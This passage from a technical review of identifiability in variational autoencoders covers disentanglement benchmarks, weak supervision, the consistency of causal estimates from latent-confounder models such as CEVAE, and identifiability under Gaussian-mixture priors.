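All of these metrics except Modularity tended to rank models similarly, with strong agreement on dSprites and two of its variants and mild agreement on the other data sets. In the journal version, which covers over 14,000 models and eight data sets, Locatello and colleagues report systematic differences between the metrics, so a high score on one metric is weaker evidence of disentanglement than it seems.

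### What the models had in common

Stronger regularisation generally reduced the total correlation of codes sampled from the encoder, as intended, but increased the total correlation of the encoder's means, which users take as the representation. The clear exception was DIP-VAE-I, which penalises correlations between the means directly.

Encoder noise can bring a penalty on sampled codes almost to zero while the means remain strongly dependent. Suppose the means of two latents have variance 0.1 and correlation 0.9, and the encoder adds independent noise of variance 0.9 to each. The sampled codes then have variance 1 and correlation 0.09. Their total correlation is 0.004 nats, compared with 0.83 for the means.

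The choice of method also mattered less than earlier papers had suggested. Locatello and colleagues fitted a regression for each data set to predict the disentanglement scores. On average, the objective alone explained 37% of the variation in scores, and the objective and its regularization strength together explained 59%. The remaining 41% came from the random seed, and a good seed often made up for a poor choice of regularization strength.

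The shares behind these averages vary widely. Objective and strength together explained between 72% and 89% of the variance on SmallNORB, depending on the metric, but between 4% and 69% on Cars3D. The shares also depend on which six strengths the researchers chose for each method. They fixed these in advance to avoid bias, and they acknowledge that other values might have favoured particular methods. Despite these reservations, the finding that no method was consistently best still holds.

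### Choosing a good run without labels

Variation between runs would matter little if users could recognise the good runs. The researchers checked whether quantities available without labels, including the reconstruction error, the KL term and the ELBO, predicted the disentanglement scores. They found some correlations but no consistent pattern, as the theorem would suggest.

The study also tested whether a user could tune a method on data with known factors and carry the setting over to new data. Each trial took the best-scoring setting for one seed and compared it, on another seed, with a model chosen at random. That setting did at least as well in 80.7% of trials when the metric and data set stayed the same. The figure fell to 59.3% with a new data set, 62.6% with a new metric, and 54.9% with both, which is hardly better than chance. Good settings transferred reliably only between dSprites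 and its coloured version. Even with a perfect setting, the user would have no way to choose among the models trained from 50 different seeds.

In their 2020 commentary, Locatello and colleagues mention one alternative, a heuristic that selects models by the stability of their results. It may help in practice, but agreement between runs shows only that training tends toward similar results, which can still be wrong.

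### Were disentangled codes more useful?

One argument for disentanglement is that a later model should need fewer labelled examples if each factor has its own coordinate. To test this, Locatello and colleagues trained classifiers on 10 to 10,000 examples to predict the true factors from the codes. They divided the accuracy at 100 examples by the accuracy at 10,000 and compared this ratio with the disentanglement scores. Models with higher scores did not reliably have higher ratios, although there was some sign of a link on Shapes3D with classifiers built from decision trees.

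This result is weaker than the others. The ratio can be high because accuracy is poor at every sample size, as it was for some AnnealedVAE models. Few of the models were well disentangled, so the study provides little evidence about what a reliably disentangled code would do.

The test conditions otherwise favored the methods. The factors were few, discrete, independent and uniformly distributed, with no confounding, whereas real causes such as severity and age are usually correlated. Nearly all the images were synthetic. However, the study did not vary the architecture or the number of latents, and it covered the leading methods of 2019. *Enforcing and Discovering Structure in Machine Learning* (Locatello, 2021) still described unsupervised model selection as challenging in practice.

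### Why VAEs sometimes find the true factors anyway

Some runs scored well, even though a normal prior gives no reason for a latent axis to line up with anything. *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE* (2018) described the cause of this alignment as unknown. *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)* (Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius, 2018) proposed an explanation. The usual encoder outputs a diagonal Gaussian, meaning one with independent coordinates. Designers chose this form for convenience, but it breaks the prior's rotational symmetry.

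The linear example makes the size of the effect exact. If a posterior is Gaussian with inverse covariance P, the best diagonal Gaussian has variances 1/P₁₁ and 1/P₂₂, and the remaining encoder error for two latents is

½ log( P₁₁ P₂₂ / det P )

In the original model P is diag(5, 2), so the error is zero. In the rotated model P has 3.5 on the diagonal and 1.5 off it, so P₁₁P₂₂ is 12.25 and the determinant is still 10. The error is ½ log(12.25/10), or about 0.10 nats per data point. The two models have the same likelihood, but the rotated model's best ELBO is about 1,000 nats lower over 10,000 patient records.

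Lucas and colleagues prove that in a linear VAE, if the directions of greatest variation in the data have distinct variances, the decoder that maximizes the ELBO has those directions, the principal components, as its columns. They also prove that the ELBO adds no local maxima to those of the likelihood. If the decoder's columns are not perpendicular, a small rotation of the latent space always raises the ELBO.

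With a nonlinear decoder the argument is local. The encoder adds noise to each latent, and the decoder turns this noise into reconstruction error. Near a given image, the error is approximately

s₁² σ₁² + s₂² σ₂²

where σⱼ² is the noise variance of latent j and sⱼ is the length of the decoder's j-th column of partial derivatives, which measures how strongly that latent affects the image. For latents that carry information, the KL term approximately fixes the total precision, so less noise on one latent means more on another. The best allocation gives the influential latent less noise, and the smallest achievable error is then proportional to s₁s₂. Rotating the latents changes the two lengths but not the area that the columns span, and for a fixed area the product of the lengths is smallest when the columns are perpendicular. In the linear example the product is 2 for the original decoder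 and 2.5 for the rotated one. Rolínek and colleagues work through a decoder with more unequal columns, where a 45-degree rotation more than doubles the error, from 24.5 to 52.4 in their units.

Their general theorem covers a simplified version of the training loss, but they also tested the proposed mechanism by letting the encoder represent correlated latents, which the usual encoder cannot do. On dSprites, this change lowered a β-VAE's score on a variant of MIG from 0.33 to 0.12, close to the 0.09 of a plain autoencoder, which has no noise. The decoder's columns also moved further from perpendicular.

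### When the accident helps

Gresele and colleagues propose, on causal grounds, that the columns of the Jacobian should be perpendicular. A standard VAE imposes something like this condition, though it was not designed to. It recovers the true latents, up to order and scale, only if the true factors affect the observations in perpendicular directions and with different strengths.

If the strengths are equal, as with W = diag(2, 2) in the linear example, every rotation has the same posterior covariance and the same ELBO. With diag(2, 1.9), a 45-degree rotation lowers the ELBO by only 0.0008 nats per data point, which the randomness of training could easily hide. In an image of a round spot, moving the spot slightly horizontally or vertically changes the pixels by the same amount, so for small movements diagonal axes work as well as horizontal and vertical ones.

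If the true causes have effects that are not perpendicular, the ELBO favours the wrong latents. For example, if the data came from the rotated linear decoder, a VAE would still return the latents of the original model, each an equal mixture of the two true causes. Medical records could easily have this problem, because illness and ageing often affect the same laboratory measurements.

Zietlow, Rolínek and Martius (2021), in *Demystifying Inductive Biases for β-VAE Based Architectures*, showed how much the benchmark results depend on a favourable match between model and data. They trained many β-VAEs and kept the runs with the highest and lowest MIG. They trained a network to add a faint pattern to each image, chosen to make the low-scoring model's codes better for reconstruction and the high-scoring model's codes worse. The pattern depended only on the true factors, which stayed the same,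 and changed no pixel of Shapes3D by more than 0.175 on a scale from 0 to 1. Then they trained new models on the altered images, and others on images with random noise of the same size.

| Method | MIG on original Shapes3D | With the designed pattern | With random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| β-VAE | 0.60 | 0.09 | 0.66 |
| FactorVAE | 0.27 | 0.07 | 0.33 |
| β-TCVAE | 0.58 | 0.24 | 0.60 |
| SlowVAE | 0.53 | 0.13 | 0.60 |
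| PCL | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.40 |

These scores are averages over ten seeds, and some vary widely between seeds (the β-VAE's 0.60 has a standard deviation of 0.31). Noise did no harm on Shapes3D but lowered several scores on dSprites. The designed pattern lowered every VAE's score on both data sets. PCL, which is not a VAE and learns from the order of images in time, was unaffected. SlowVAE assumes that factors rarely change between successive images, and this assumption has been proved to give identifiability, but its score still fell sharply. Zietlow and colleagues infer that the trained network relied more on the accidental alignment than on this assumption.

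The pattern was designed to make VAEs fail, so the experiment doesn't estimate how often natural data would cause the same failure. The paper leaves open whether real data have the convenient structure of the benchmarks. Its method suggests a reason for the large effect of the seed in the 2019 study: several latent coordinate systems give nearly equal values of the objective, and the initial weights determine which one the model learns.

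### Using a few labels

A small amount of other information might identify a good run if the images cannot. In *Disentangling Factors of Variation Using Few Labels*, Locatello, Tschannen and colleagues (2019) trained more than 52,000 models on four of the data sets, with the true factors labelled for either 100 or 1,000 images. A hundred images make up 0.01% of dSprites and 0.5% of Cars3D. The impossibility theorem does not apply because each label is a direct observation of z.

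Labels can be used to choose among models trained without them. MIG and DCI Disentanglement, computed on only 100 labelled images, ranked the models much as the full test did. Coarse labels with at most five values worked about as well. Replacing 10% of the labels at random did little harm, but labelling only two of the factors did more. Locatello and colleagues therefore recommend labelling more factors roughly rather than fewer precisely. Selection can only pick from the models that training produced, so on data like the altered Shapes3D images there might be no good model to pick.

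Labels can also be used during training, by adding a loss term that ties particular latents to the labelled factors. With 100 exact labels, this beat using them only to select models in 70.5% of comparisons across metrics and data sets. With coarse labels the figure was 64.8%, and with noisy ones 67.5%. When only two factors had labels, the two approaches tied. An encoder trained on the labelled images alone did worse than either on SmallNORB, so the unlabelled images still helped shape the representation, even though the labels fixed its axes.

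### Using pairs of observations

Labels require someone who knows what the factors are. In *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, Locatello, Poole and colleagues (2020) instead use pairs of images that differ in some factors but not others, such as two nearby frames of a video of a robot arm, with no record of which factors changed.

In their model, the second image of a pair keeps a random subset of the first image's factors and draws new values for the remaining k. The theorem assumes that:

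- the factors are independent and continuous, with identical distributions;
- the decoder is smooth and invertible, with a smooth inverse;
- k is fixed and known;
- for every factor, there is some chance that two independent pairs have that factor, and no other, among the shared factors of both.

Any model of this form that matches the distribution of pairs then recovers the true factors, up to reordering and a separate transformation of each factor.

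The two uniform latents of the previous section show why pairs help. Take two patients of median age, one with median severity and one at the 90th percentile. In the original latents, only severity differs. In the rival latents, the first patient is at (0.50, 0.50) and the second at (0.82, 0.82), so both coordinates differ. A model built on the rival latents can only produce pairs that share one of its coordinates, so it cannot produce this pair. The rival therefore matches the distribution of single records but not the distribution of pairs. With more than two factors, a pair may share a group of them, and the last condition in the list lets overlaps between groups isolate each factor.

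The training method is a small change to a β-VAE. For each pair, it compares the encoder's two distributions coordinate by coordinate. Where the KL divergence is small, it treats the coordinate as shared and replaces both distributions with an average. It leaves the other coordinates unchanged. The cut-off is halfway between the largest and smallest divergence, so the user doesn't need to know k. The experiments compared 6,000 models trained with this method or related ones to 9,000 unsupervised models, on five data sets that included images of a real robot. The new method consistently scored higher. It worked best when few factors changed, and usually with β = 1, the plain ELBO.

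Reconstruction error on pairs also tracked disentanglement, so Locatello and colleagues could choose good runs without labels, which the 2019 study had failed to do for single images. Runs with low reconstruction error tended to allow more accurate predictions when, for example, a factor that was constant in training varied in the test. They also gave fairer classifiers and faster learning on a visual reasoning puzzle when examples were scarce. These findings partly answer the 2019 study's negative result, which came from models that seldom separated the factors.

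The researchers made their pairs by resampling factors from a known list, so each changed factor took its new value independently of the others. This may not hold for two visits by the same patient, because age and severity may rise together. Pairs in which every factor changes at once also give the method no information for separating the factors.

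## Rissanen and Marttinen's critique: causal estimates built on unidentified latents

The disentanglement benchmarks compared each latent coordinate with a known factor. In a causal study, the latents serve only to estimate the effect of a treatment, and the estimate can be right even if no coordinate matches a real factor. Louizos, Shalit and colleagues (2017), in *Causal Effect Inference with Deep Latent-Variable Models*, proposed the causal effect variational autoencoder (CEVAE) for this purpose. Rissanen and Marttinen (2021), in *A Critical Look at the Consistency of Causal Estimation*, examined whether its estimates approach the true effect as the data set grows. Sometimes they do, and when they don't, the choice of latent coordinates is not the cause.

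### The causal effect VAE

A confounder is a variable that influences both who receives a treatment and what happens to them afterwards. If doctors give a drug mainly to severely ill patients, treated patients may do worse than untreated ones even though the drug helps. An analyst can compare patients of equal severity if the records include it, and otherwise may still have proxies, which are noisy measurements of the confounder, such as laboratory results. Louizos and colleagues use socio-economic status as their example of a confounder, with income and place of residence as proxies.

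CEVAE models a hidden confounder z, proxies x, a treatment t and an outcome y. The confounder influences the other three variables and the treatment influences the outcome, so the joint distribution factors as p(z)p(x|z)p(t|z)p(y|z,t). The prior p(z) is standard normal, and neural networks supply the other factors, with separate outcome networks for treated and untreated people. The encoder estimates z from x, t and y. Training maximises the ELBO plus two extra terms that train auxiliary networks to predict treatment and outcome from the proxies, because neither is known yet for a new patient.

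After training, the adjustment formula gives the effect:

p(y|do(t)) = ∫ p(y|z,t) p(z) dz

The notation do(t) means somebody sets the treatment, as in a randomised trial. In observational data, p(y|t) averages the same p(y|z,t) over p(z|t), the distribution of the confounder among people who received t. The adjustment formula instead averages over p(z), the confounder's distribution in the whole population. For a patient with known proxies x, p(z|x) replaces p(z).

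Theorem 1 of the 2017 CEVAE paper states that if the method recovers the joint distribution of z, x, t and y, it also recovers the treatment effect. The proof is short because the formula for the effect contains only quantities that the joint distribution determines. The premise is harder to justify. Louizos and colleagues assume that the joint distribution can be approximately recovered from x, t and y, and cite special cases in which this was already known, such as three independent measurements of a categorical z. They admit that little theory shows when a VAE finds the true model. Their stated concern is mostly that training may miss the best solution, but the impossibility theorem shows that the best solution is also not unique.

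Their experiments were encouraging. In a simulation with a binary confounder, methods that adjusted directly for the proxy did not improve as the sample grew from 1,000 to 30,000, while CEVAE had a much smaller error. They also built a benchmark from 11,984 pairs of American twins who each weighed less than 2 kg at birth. The "treatment" was being the heavier twin, which lowered first-year mortality from 18.9% to 16.4%. They hid one twin of each pair depending on the length of the pregnancy, recorded in ten categories, and gave the methods only three noisy copies of that variable plus 45 other covariates. CEVAE did slightly worse than its rivals on the average effect when the copies were accurate and much better when they were noisy. Its error stayed low even when the copies were pure noise, so it could not have recovered the confounder from them, although some of the other covariates may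 carry information about it.

### One data set, several effects

A small linear example shows what is at stake. Let z be standard normal, and let every coefficient and every noise variance equal 1:

x₁ = z + noise
x₂ = z + noise
t = z + noise
y = t + z + noise

The true effect of raising t by one unit is to raise y by 1. The analyst sees only x₁, x₂, t and y. Their variances and covariances include Var(t) = 2, Cov(t, y) = 3, Cov(x₁, x₂) = 1, Cov(x₁, t) = Cov(x₂, t) = 1 and Cov(x₂, y) = 2.

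Regressing y on t alone gives a coefficient of 1.5, because people with high t also tend to have high z. Adding both proxies to the regression removes only part of the bias. The best guess of z given x₁, x₂ and t is (x₁ + x₂ + t)/4, so the coefficient on t is still 1/4 too high, at 1.25. With n proxies of this quality, the coefficient is 1 + 1/(n + 2), so the bias approaches zero only as n grows.

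Kuroki and Pearl found in 2014 that two proxies with independent errors are enough to remove the bias completely. Rissanen and Marttinen derive the formula by writing out every covariance in terms of the coefficients and solving for the effect:

effect = [Cov(t,y) Cov(x₁,x₂) − Cov(x₂,y) Cov(x₁,t)] / [Var(t) Cov(x₁,x₂) − Cov(x₁,t) Cov(x₂,t)]

With the numbers above this is (3 × 1 − 2 × 1) / (2 × 1 − 1 × 1) = 1.

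| Calculation | Estimated effect | Causal assumption under which it is right |
|---|---|---|
| Regress y on t | 1.5 | t and y have no common cause |
| Regress y on t, x₁ and x₂ | 1.25 | x₁ and x₂ are themselves the only common causes |
| Kuroki and Pearl's formula | 1 | one hidden common cause, which x₁ and x₂ measure with independent errors |

All three assumptions are compatible with the same distribution of x, t and y, so no statistical test on these data can distinguish between them. Rissanen and Marttinen suspect this caused some confusion about CEVAE, because the 2017 experiments included benchmarks without hidden confounding, where the middle row of the table applies and CEVAE's causal graph is wrong.

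### Relabelling the confounder does no harm

Rissanen and Marttinen write that recovering the full joint distribution is "strictly speaking, impossible", and cite the impossibility theorem of Locatello and colleagues. This does not necessarily rule out causal estimation with CEVAE, because Theorem 1 requires more than a causal estimate needs.

Take any invertible map h and let z′ = h(z). Give z′ the distribution that h(z) has, and let each decoder undo h first, as in the impossibility proof. The new model, p′, fits the data exactly as well, and

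∫ p′(y|z′,t) p′(z′) dz′ = ∫ p(y|z,t) p(z) dz

so the estimated effect is the same. In the linear example, z′ = −2z has variance 4 and enters all four equations with coefficient −0.5, but the coefficient of t in the equation for y is still 1. If severity and age are the confounders, the completely entangled versions of them are just as good for adjustment. The effect for a patient with given proxies doesn't change either, because the posterior p(z|x) moves along with h.

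This holds only if h is invertible and the same h applies throughout the model. If the fitted latent merges mild and severe cases, confounding remains within the merged group. If treated patients are relabelled by one map and untreated patients by another, the formula compares outcomes for people with the same z′ but different severity. The invariance also applies only to the effect of t, not to the effect of changing the confounder itself.

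The harmful rivals are models that fit equally well but are not relabellings of the true one. Suppose an analyst of the linear example allows a second latent, z₂, which influences t and y but neither proxy:

x₁ = z₁ + noise, x₂ = z₁ + noise (noise variance 1)
t = z₁ + 0.89 z₂ + noise (variance 0.2)
y = 2 z₁ + 1.12 z₂ + noise (variance 0.75)

These equations reproduce every variance and covariance of the original, up to rounding, but the treatment has no effect in them. Other coefficients give an effect of 5, −5, or any other number, with the same perfect fit. The diagonal encoder distinguished between rotated models in the disentanglement experiments, but it can't distinguish between these models. For each of them, some rotation of (z₁, z₂) makes the posterior covariance diagonal, and because a rotation only relabels the latents, it doesn't change the effect. The ELBO then equals the log-likelihood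 for all of them.

### Causal identifiability, model identifiability and consistency

In causal inference, "identifiable" usually refers to an effect, and in statistics to a model's parameters. Rissanen and Marttinen distinguish these two meanings and also consider consistency, the property a user wants.

| Property | Question | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Causal identifiability | Do the distribution of x, t and y and the causal assumptions determine the effect? | A hidden cause of t and y may have no proxy |
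| Model identifiability | Do all the best-fitting versions of the chosen model give the same effect? | The model may have a spare latent dimension |
| Consistency | Does the estimate approach the true effect as the data grow? | Either of the above, or a latent of the wrong type |

Model identifiability in this sense is weaker than identifiability of the whole prior and decoder, because only the causal effect has to agree. It also does not guarantee a correct answer, since a misspecified model can give a unique but wrong estimate.

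Rissanen and Marttinen therefore drop the assumption that z is the true confounder. They treat the whole procedure, training followed by adjustment, as an estimator of the effect, and ask when it is consistent. They measure error by the average interventional distance, which is the absolute difference between the estimated and true p(y|do(t)), summed over outcomes and averaged over the treatments in the data. The more common measure, the error in the difference between treated and untreated averages, can be zero when both averages are off by the same amount.

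### Simple data with a known answer

Their first data sets followed the form of the linear example, with randomly drawn coefficients. Proposition 1 states that a linear CEVAE with one latent dimension gives the correct effect at the global optimum of the ELBO with infinite data. The model posterior is normal with a mean linear in x, t and y, so the encoder can match it exactly, and maximising the ELBO then also maximises the likelihood. The optimal model reproduces the true covariances, from which Kuroki and Pearl's formula gives the true effect. The argument does not depend on the coordinates of z, so flipping the sign of z does not change the estimated effect.

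In practice, people would use a version with neural networks and spare latent dimensions. Rissanen and Marttinen tested one with three-layer networks and ten latents. It was somewhat less accurate than the linear version and the formula, but its error fell steadily with more data. The same was true for four other sets of coefficients.

Posterior collapse explains this success, which is otherwise surprising because a second latent can freely change the effect. All ten large models that the researchers inspected used a single latent and left the other nine at the prior. When the researchers started a linear model with two latents from hand-picked values, it settled on a wrong effect, with an ELBO indistinguishable from that of a correct model. One latent reconstructed the proxies, and the other carried part of the link between t and y, as in the equations with z₂ above. This rarely happened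 from random starting values. The researchers then discouraged collapse in a linear model with ten latents by giving the KL term a low weight early in training. In twenty runs on 2,000 samples, the estimates scattered, although the final loss was again as good as that of the correct one-latent model.

Collapse is an inductive bias that happens to suit these data because they were generated with one confounder. If the equations with z₂ had generated the data, a collapsed model would have estimated a treatment effect of 1 when the true effect was 0.

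All variables in the next data sets were binary, including the confounder, but CEVAE kept its normal prior. An analytical method by Miao, Geng and Tchetgen Tchetgen became more accurate each time the sample size increased, so the effect was causally identifiable. CEVAE gave reasonable estimates but did not converge to the truth. Four further sets of probabilities gave similar results, with one possible exception. In that case, confounding was so weak that an unadjusted estimate would also have worked (the true outcome probability without treatment was 0.468, against 0.473 in the raw data). A CEVAE with a binary latent did well on the main data set but got stuck in poor local optima on some of the others.

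This result limits what the 2017 simulation established. That simulation also used a binary confounder, and a CEVAE with a continuous latent beat methods that adjusted for the proxy directly. Those methods are biased, so beating them does not show that the CEVAE is unbiased.

### Complicated proxies

Much of the variation in real proxies is unrelated to the confounder. To imitate this, Rissanen and Marttinen added a third proxy to the linear data, pure noise with a standard deviation of 20, and rotated the three proxies so that the noise spread over all of them. A CEVAE with one latent failed because it used its latent to encode the noise, which dominates the reconstruction error. With two latents, it estimated the effect correctly. An analyst therefore can't safely default to the smallest latent space, but a larger one allows the wrong solutions described above.

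Duplicated proxies cause a different failure. Medical records often contain near-duplicates, such as two tests of the same blood sample, whose errors are shared. CEVAE assumes that the proxies are independent given z, so its latents have to account for the shared error. In the extreme case covered by Proposition 2, the data are linear and each of the two proxies appears twice. With two latents, the ELBO can then grow without limit while the estimate converges to the one obtained by adjusting directly for the proxies.

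The reason is that reconstructing a proxy and its copy raises the ELBO by more than the KL term lowers it. Suppose that one latent stores x₁, and let s be the standard deviation of the encoder's noise, with the decoder's noise shrinking in proportion. As s falls, each reconstructed proxy adds −log s to the ELBO, while the KL term subtracts −log s once. For a single proxy the two cancel. For a proxy and its copy, the ELBO gains −log s overall, which is 4.6 nats per patient at s = 0.01 and has no upper bound. The latents then become the proxies, and the model becomes the one in the middle row of the first table, in which x₁ and x₂ are the common causes. In the worked example, its estimate would be 1.25.

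The experiment used copies of the proxies with a little added noise. With the coefficients that Rissanen and Marttinen chose, the true effect is 1, direct adjustment gives about 1.17 and no adjustment gives 1.24. CEVAE's estimate settled at the direct-adjustment value. Duplication doubles the proxies' share of the objective, so the natural remedy is to multiply that share by 0.5, and this moved the estimate to the true value. Smaller factors made it wrong again, and near zero it reached the no-adjustment value.

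Proposition 3 covers the case where the proxy term has weight zero. One set of global optima then gives p(y|do(t)) = p(y|t), because the latent has no link to the treatment or none to the outcome. (The published proof misstates the conditional variance of y, which should be Var(y) − Cov(t,y)²/Var(t), but this doesn't affect the conclusion.) Other optima exist, since t and y alone are compatible with any effect. In practice, training ended at or near the first set, which makes no adjustment for confounding.

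Three further experiments used real data in part.

- **Infant health.** The Infant Health and Development Program studied intensive child care for premature infants. Rissanen and Marttinen hid one of its 25 covariates to act as the confounder, kept the rest as proxies and simulated treatments and test scores. The original has only 747 children, so they trained a separate VAE to generate more. As the sample grew, CEVAE's estimate approached the direct-adjustment value and not the truth. Some weights on the proxy term gave roughly correct estimates, but none did so consistently.
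- **Digit images.** A generative network trained on MNIST produced images from three latent numbers, one of which also influenced a binary treatment and outcome. The proxies were the images and one extra noisy measurement. With the image term at full weight, the estimates had not settled after 500 passes through the data. Weights of 0.1 and 0.01 gave stable but wrong answers, and 0.05 gave almost exactly the right one. Repeated runs confirmed the pattern.
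- **Twins.** The researchers resampled the 2017 benchmark to obtain larger data sets, with a 20% chance of error in each proxy bit. The errors were of about the same size as those reported in 2017, but they did not shrink with more data. Ten runs on the same 50,000 samples ended at different estimates, and a lower final loss did not mark the better ones.

The digit experiment shows that a deep model can extract a confounder from images, but the researchers knew that 0.05 was the right weight only because they knew the true effect. A user can't choose the weight by comparing losses, because changing the weight changes the loss itself. A user can choose it on a similar data set with a known effect only if that data set's proxies have the same redundancies.

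### The reach of the critique

Rissanen and Marttinen acknowledge that they studied one model and that their evidence is mainly empirical, so it can't prove that the same failures occur on every data set. They present the negative results as counterexamples and say they don't want to discourage research on such models.

Some of the counterexamples are stronger evidence against CEVAE than others. An analytical method recovers the effect from the linear and binary data, so missing information cannot explain CEVAE's failures there. Nobody has proved that the effect is causally identifiable from the infant-health data, so missing information could in principle explain the failure there, although the estimate did go to the value that the copied-proxy mechanism predicts. The study covered only effects for the whole population. Effects for individual patients also depend on p(z|x), so they are subject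 to encoder errors that the population formula avoids.

### Later methods

Wu and Fukumizu (2021), in *Towards Principled Causal Effect Estimation by Deep Identifiable Models*, cite the critique as evidence that CEVAE often fails. Their model, Intact-VAE, is designed to recover a prognostic score instead of the confounder. A prognostic score is a summary of a patient that contains everything relevant to the outcome. The prior of z depends on the covariates, following Khemakhem and colleagues, and the decoder produces only the outcome. Wu and Fukumizu prove that within each treatment group the outcome function is identifiable up to a scaling and shift of each latent, if the function is injective and the prior varies enough with the covariates.

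The qualifier "within each treatment group" matters because adjustment needs the same relabelling in both groups. Wu and Fukumizu acknowledge that their theorem doesn't by itself identify the effect. They prove identification only for the case where the observed covariates capture all the confounding, and offer "preliminary thoughts" on the hidden case. An earlier paper on the method, *Intact-VAE* (2021), had claimed identification with hidden confounding "under certain settings".

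In simulations, Intact-VAE had smaller errors than CEVAE, with and without hidden confounding. On a semi-synthetic social network data set with a true effect of 1, its estimates were between 1.68 and 2.08, while an unadjusted comparison gave more than 4. It removed most of the bias, but the remaining error was still large enough to mislead anyone who relied on the estimates. On the infant-health benchmark, it worked best with ten latent variables and a single test score as the outcome. A continuous function from ten numbers to one can't be injective, so the identifiability theorem doesn't cover that model.

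Other methods use the theorem of Khemakhem and colleagues. *Causal Inference with Conditional Front-Door Adjustment and Identifiable Variational Autoencoder* (2023) lets the prior of the latents depend on the treatment and an observed covariate, and assumes an injective decoder. *Causal Effect Estimation using identifiable Variational AutoEncoder with Latent Confounders* (2024) obtains latents up to a permutation and a separate nonlinear function of each one. If those functions are invertible, this is a stronger result than adjustment requires. It remains an open question whether the prior depends on the observed variable as such methods assume.

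A VAE may be unnecessary for categorical confounders. *Causal Inference with Categorical Unobserved Confounder via Mixture Learning* (Saha, Bates and Shah, 2026) assumes a confounder with finitely many values and at least three proxies that are independent given its value. Each proxy's distributions under the different values must also be linearly independent. A classical theorem then identifies the groups up to a harmless relabelling, and the average effect follows with parametric models of treatment and outcome. The estimation method decomposes a table of three-way associations among the proxies and has error bounds for finite samples, which CEVAE lacks. On data about smoking in pregnancy and birth weight, it found three groups that correspond to socio-economic classes. The twins benchmark has a categorical confounder and three independent noisy copies, so a lack of information in principle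 doesn't explain CEVAE's trouble there.

Jung (2026), in *Proximal Balancing for Causal Effect Estimation under Unmeasured Confounding*, avoids a latent model, partly because a learned latent need not match the confounder. The method holds out one block of proxies and learns a summary of the rest. If the treatment is independent of the held-out block given that summary, the analyst adjusts for the summary. The analyst can test this independence with data. Jung also assumes that the held-out block doesn't influence treatment and that it reflects every difference in the hidden variables that matters for the outcome. Neither assumption can be tested in the same way.

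The linear example fails the check. Holding out x₁ leaves only x₂, and given x₂ the covariance between x₁ and t is still 0.5, so no summary of x₂ can balance x₁ across the treatment groups. The remaining proxies must reveal nearly everything about the confounder that influenced treatment, as a detailed medical image might. The method at least gives a warning when they don't, unlike CEVAE on the twins data.

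*Proxy-Guided Measurement Calibration* instead adjusts for latents from an identifiable model. It estimates how much biased reporting shifts recorded outcomes such as disaster losses. One VAE learns content latents from proxies that the bias can't affect, and another learns a binary indicator of bias. The method then compares each record with a high bias score to its nearest low-score neighbours in the content space. To justify this, the paper cites Kivva and colleagues' theorem that latents with a Gaussian mixture prior and a piecewise affine decoder can be recovered up to an invertible affine map.

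That is enough for an exact adjustment integral, but nearest neighbours are more sensitive because an affine map can stretch one coordinate and change which records are closest. This difference fades as the sample becomes dense. The bias indicator, whose effect the method aims to estimate, is also latent, and the relabelling argument covers only the content variables. For the indicator, the method relies on the assumptions that it has two values and that the bias never lowers the recorded outcome.

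The experiments also depart from the theorem by using a standard normal prior instead of a mixture. With a true shift of 10 in simulated data, the average estimates lay between 7.6 and 8.6 for 500 observations and between 7.9 and 9.2 for 10,000. Twenty times as much data removed little of the error, and the theorem does not guarantee that more data would remove the rest, because the fitted models did not have a mixture prior.

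## Gaussian mixture priors with piecewise affine decoders

Kivva and colleagues proved the theorem behind that calibration method. If the latents follow a mixture of Gaussians and the decoder is affine on each of several regions, the distribution of x determines the distribution of the latents up to an invertible affine map. The theorem requires no labels, pairs of observations or other extra information. Many VAEs already have such a prior and decoder, because ReLU networks are piecewise affine and practitioners use mixture priors when they want the latent space to contain clusters.

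### The assumptions

The model is again x = f(z) + noise, with m latents and n observed variables. The theorem assumes that:

1. The prior is a finite mixture of Gaussians, p(z) = λ₁N(μ₁, Σ₁) + … + λ_J N(μ_J, Σ_J). The modeller need not know the number of components J, the weights, the means or the covariances. The latents may be correlated within a component, but the proof requires every covariance matrix to be invertible.
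2. The decoder f is piecewise affine, with any number of regions.
3. The decoder is weakly injective, a condition explained below.
4. The noise is independent of z and has a known distribution.
5. There are no more latents than observed variables, so m ≤ n.

Suppose (P, f) and (P′, f′) both satisfy these assumptions and give the same distribution of x. Then there is an invertible affine map h such that P′ is the distribution of h(z) when z follows P. The two mixtures have the same number of components, and h maps each component of P to a component of P′ with the same weight.

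A decoder f is weakly injective if it meets two conditions. First, in some ball of observations, every point that f can produce comes from exactly one latent value. Second, the observations that come from infinitely many latent values have measure zero within the output of f. Outside the ball, f may send several latent values to the same observation. The function max(0, z) is weakly injective even though it sends every negative z to 0, because each positive output comes from one z. The function |z| is not, because every positive output comes from two values of z.

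Leaky ReLU networks, which multiply negative inputs by a small constant instead of replacing them with zero, are injective for almost all weights if no layer is narrower than the one before. Kivva and colleagues state a similar result for ordinary ReLU networks whose output has at least as many dimensions as the latent space, but those conditions are not sufficient. A ReLU network with layers of width 1, 2, 2 and 2 can compute (|z|, 0). Its first hidden layer outputs the positive and negative parts of z. One unit in the next layer adds them, and the other outputs zero because its input is always negative. Small changes to the weights do not remove the fold. Folds are less likely to be a problem when n is much larger than m, because two pieces of the decoder then usually land on different flat patches, which overlap in at most a set of measure zero. Still, anyone using a ReLU decoder has to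 check weak injectivity.

The fourth assumption lets the analyst remove the noise. The characteristic function (Fourier transform) of x is the product of those of f(z) and the noise. If the noise's characteristic function is known and never zero, as with Gaussian noise of known variance, dividing by it gives the distribution of f(z). The theorem fails when the noise level is unknown. For example, if f(z) = z and two clusters have centres 3 apart, clusters of variance 1 with noise of variance 1 give the same data distribution as clusters of variance 1.5 with noise of variance 0.5. The centres are 3 standard deviations apart in the first model and 2.4 in the second, and affine maps preserve this ratio, so no affine map turns one model's clusters into the other's. The theorem as stated therefore does not cover a VAE that learns its noise variance.

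The fifth assumption excludes decoders whose output does not depend on every latent. For example, if f(z₁, z₂) = z₁, changing z₂ does not change the data.

### The argument in one dimension

Let z follow 0.3 N(−1, 1) + 0.7 N(2, 1), and let f(z) = z for negative z and 2z for positive z, with the noise already removed. Negative observations come from negative latents at slope 1, so for x < 0 the density of x is

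0.3 N(x; −1, 1) + 0.7 N(x; 2, 1)

Positive observations are twice the latent value. Doubling a Gaussian variable doubles its mean and quadruples its variance, so for x > 0 the density is

0.3 N(x; −2, 4) + 0.7 N(x; 4, 4)

At zero the density drops from 0.110 to 0.055, because the steeper piece spreads the same probability over twice the length.

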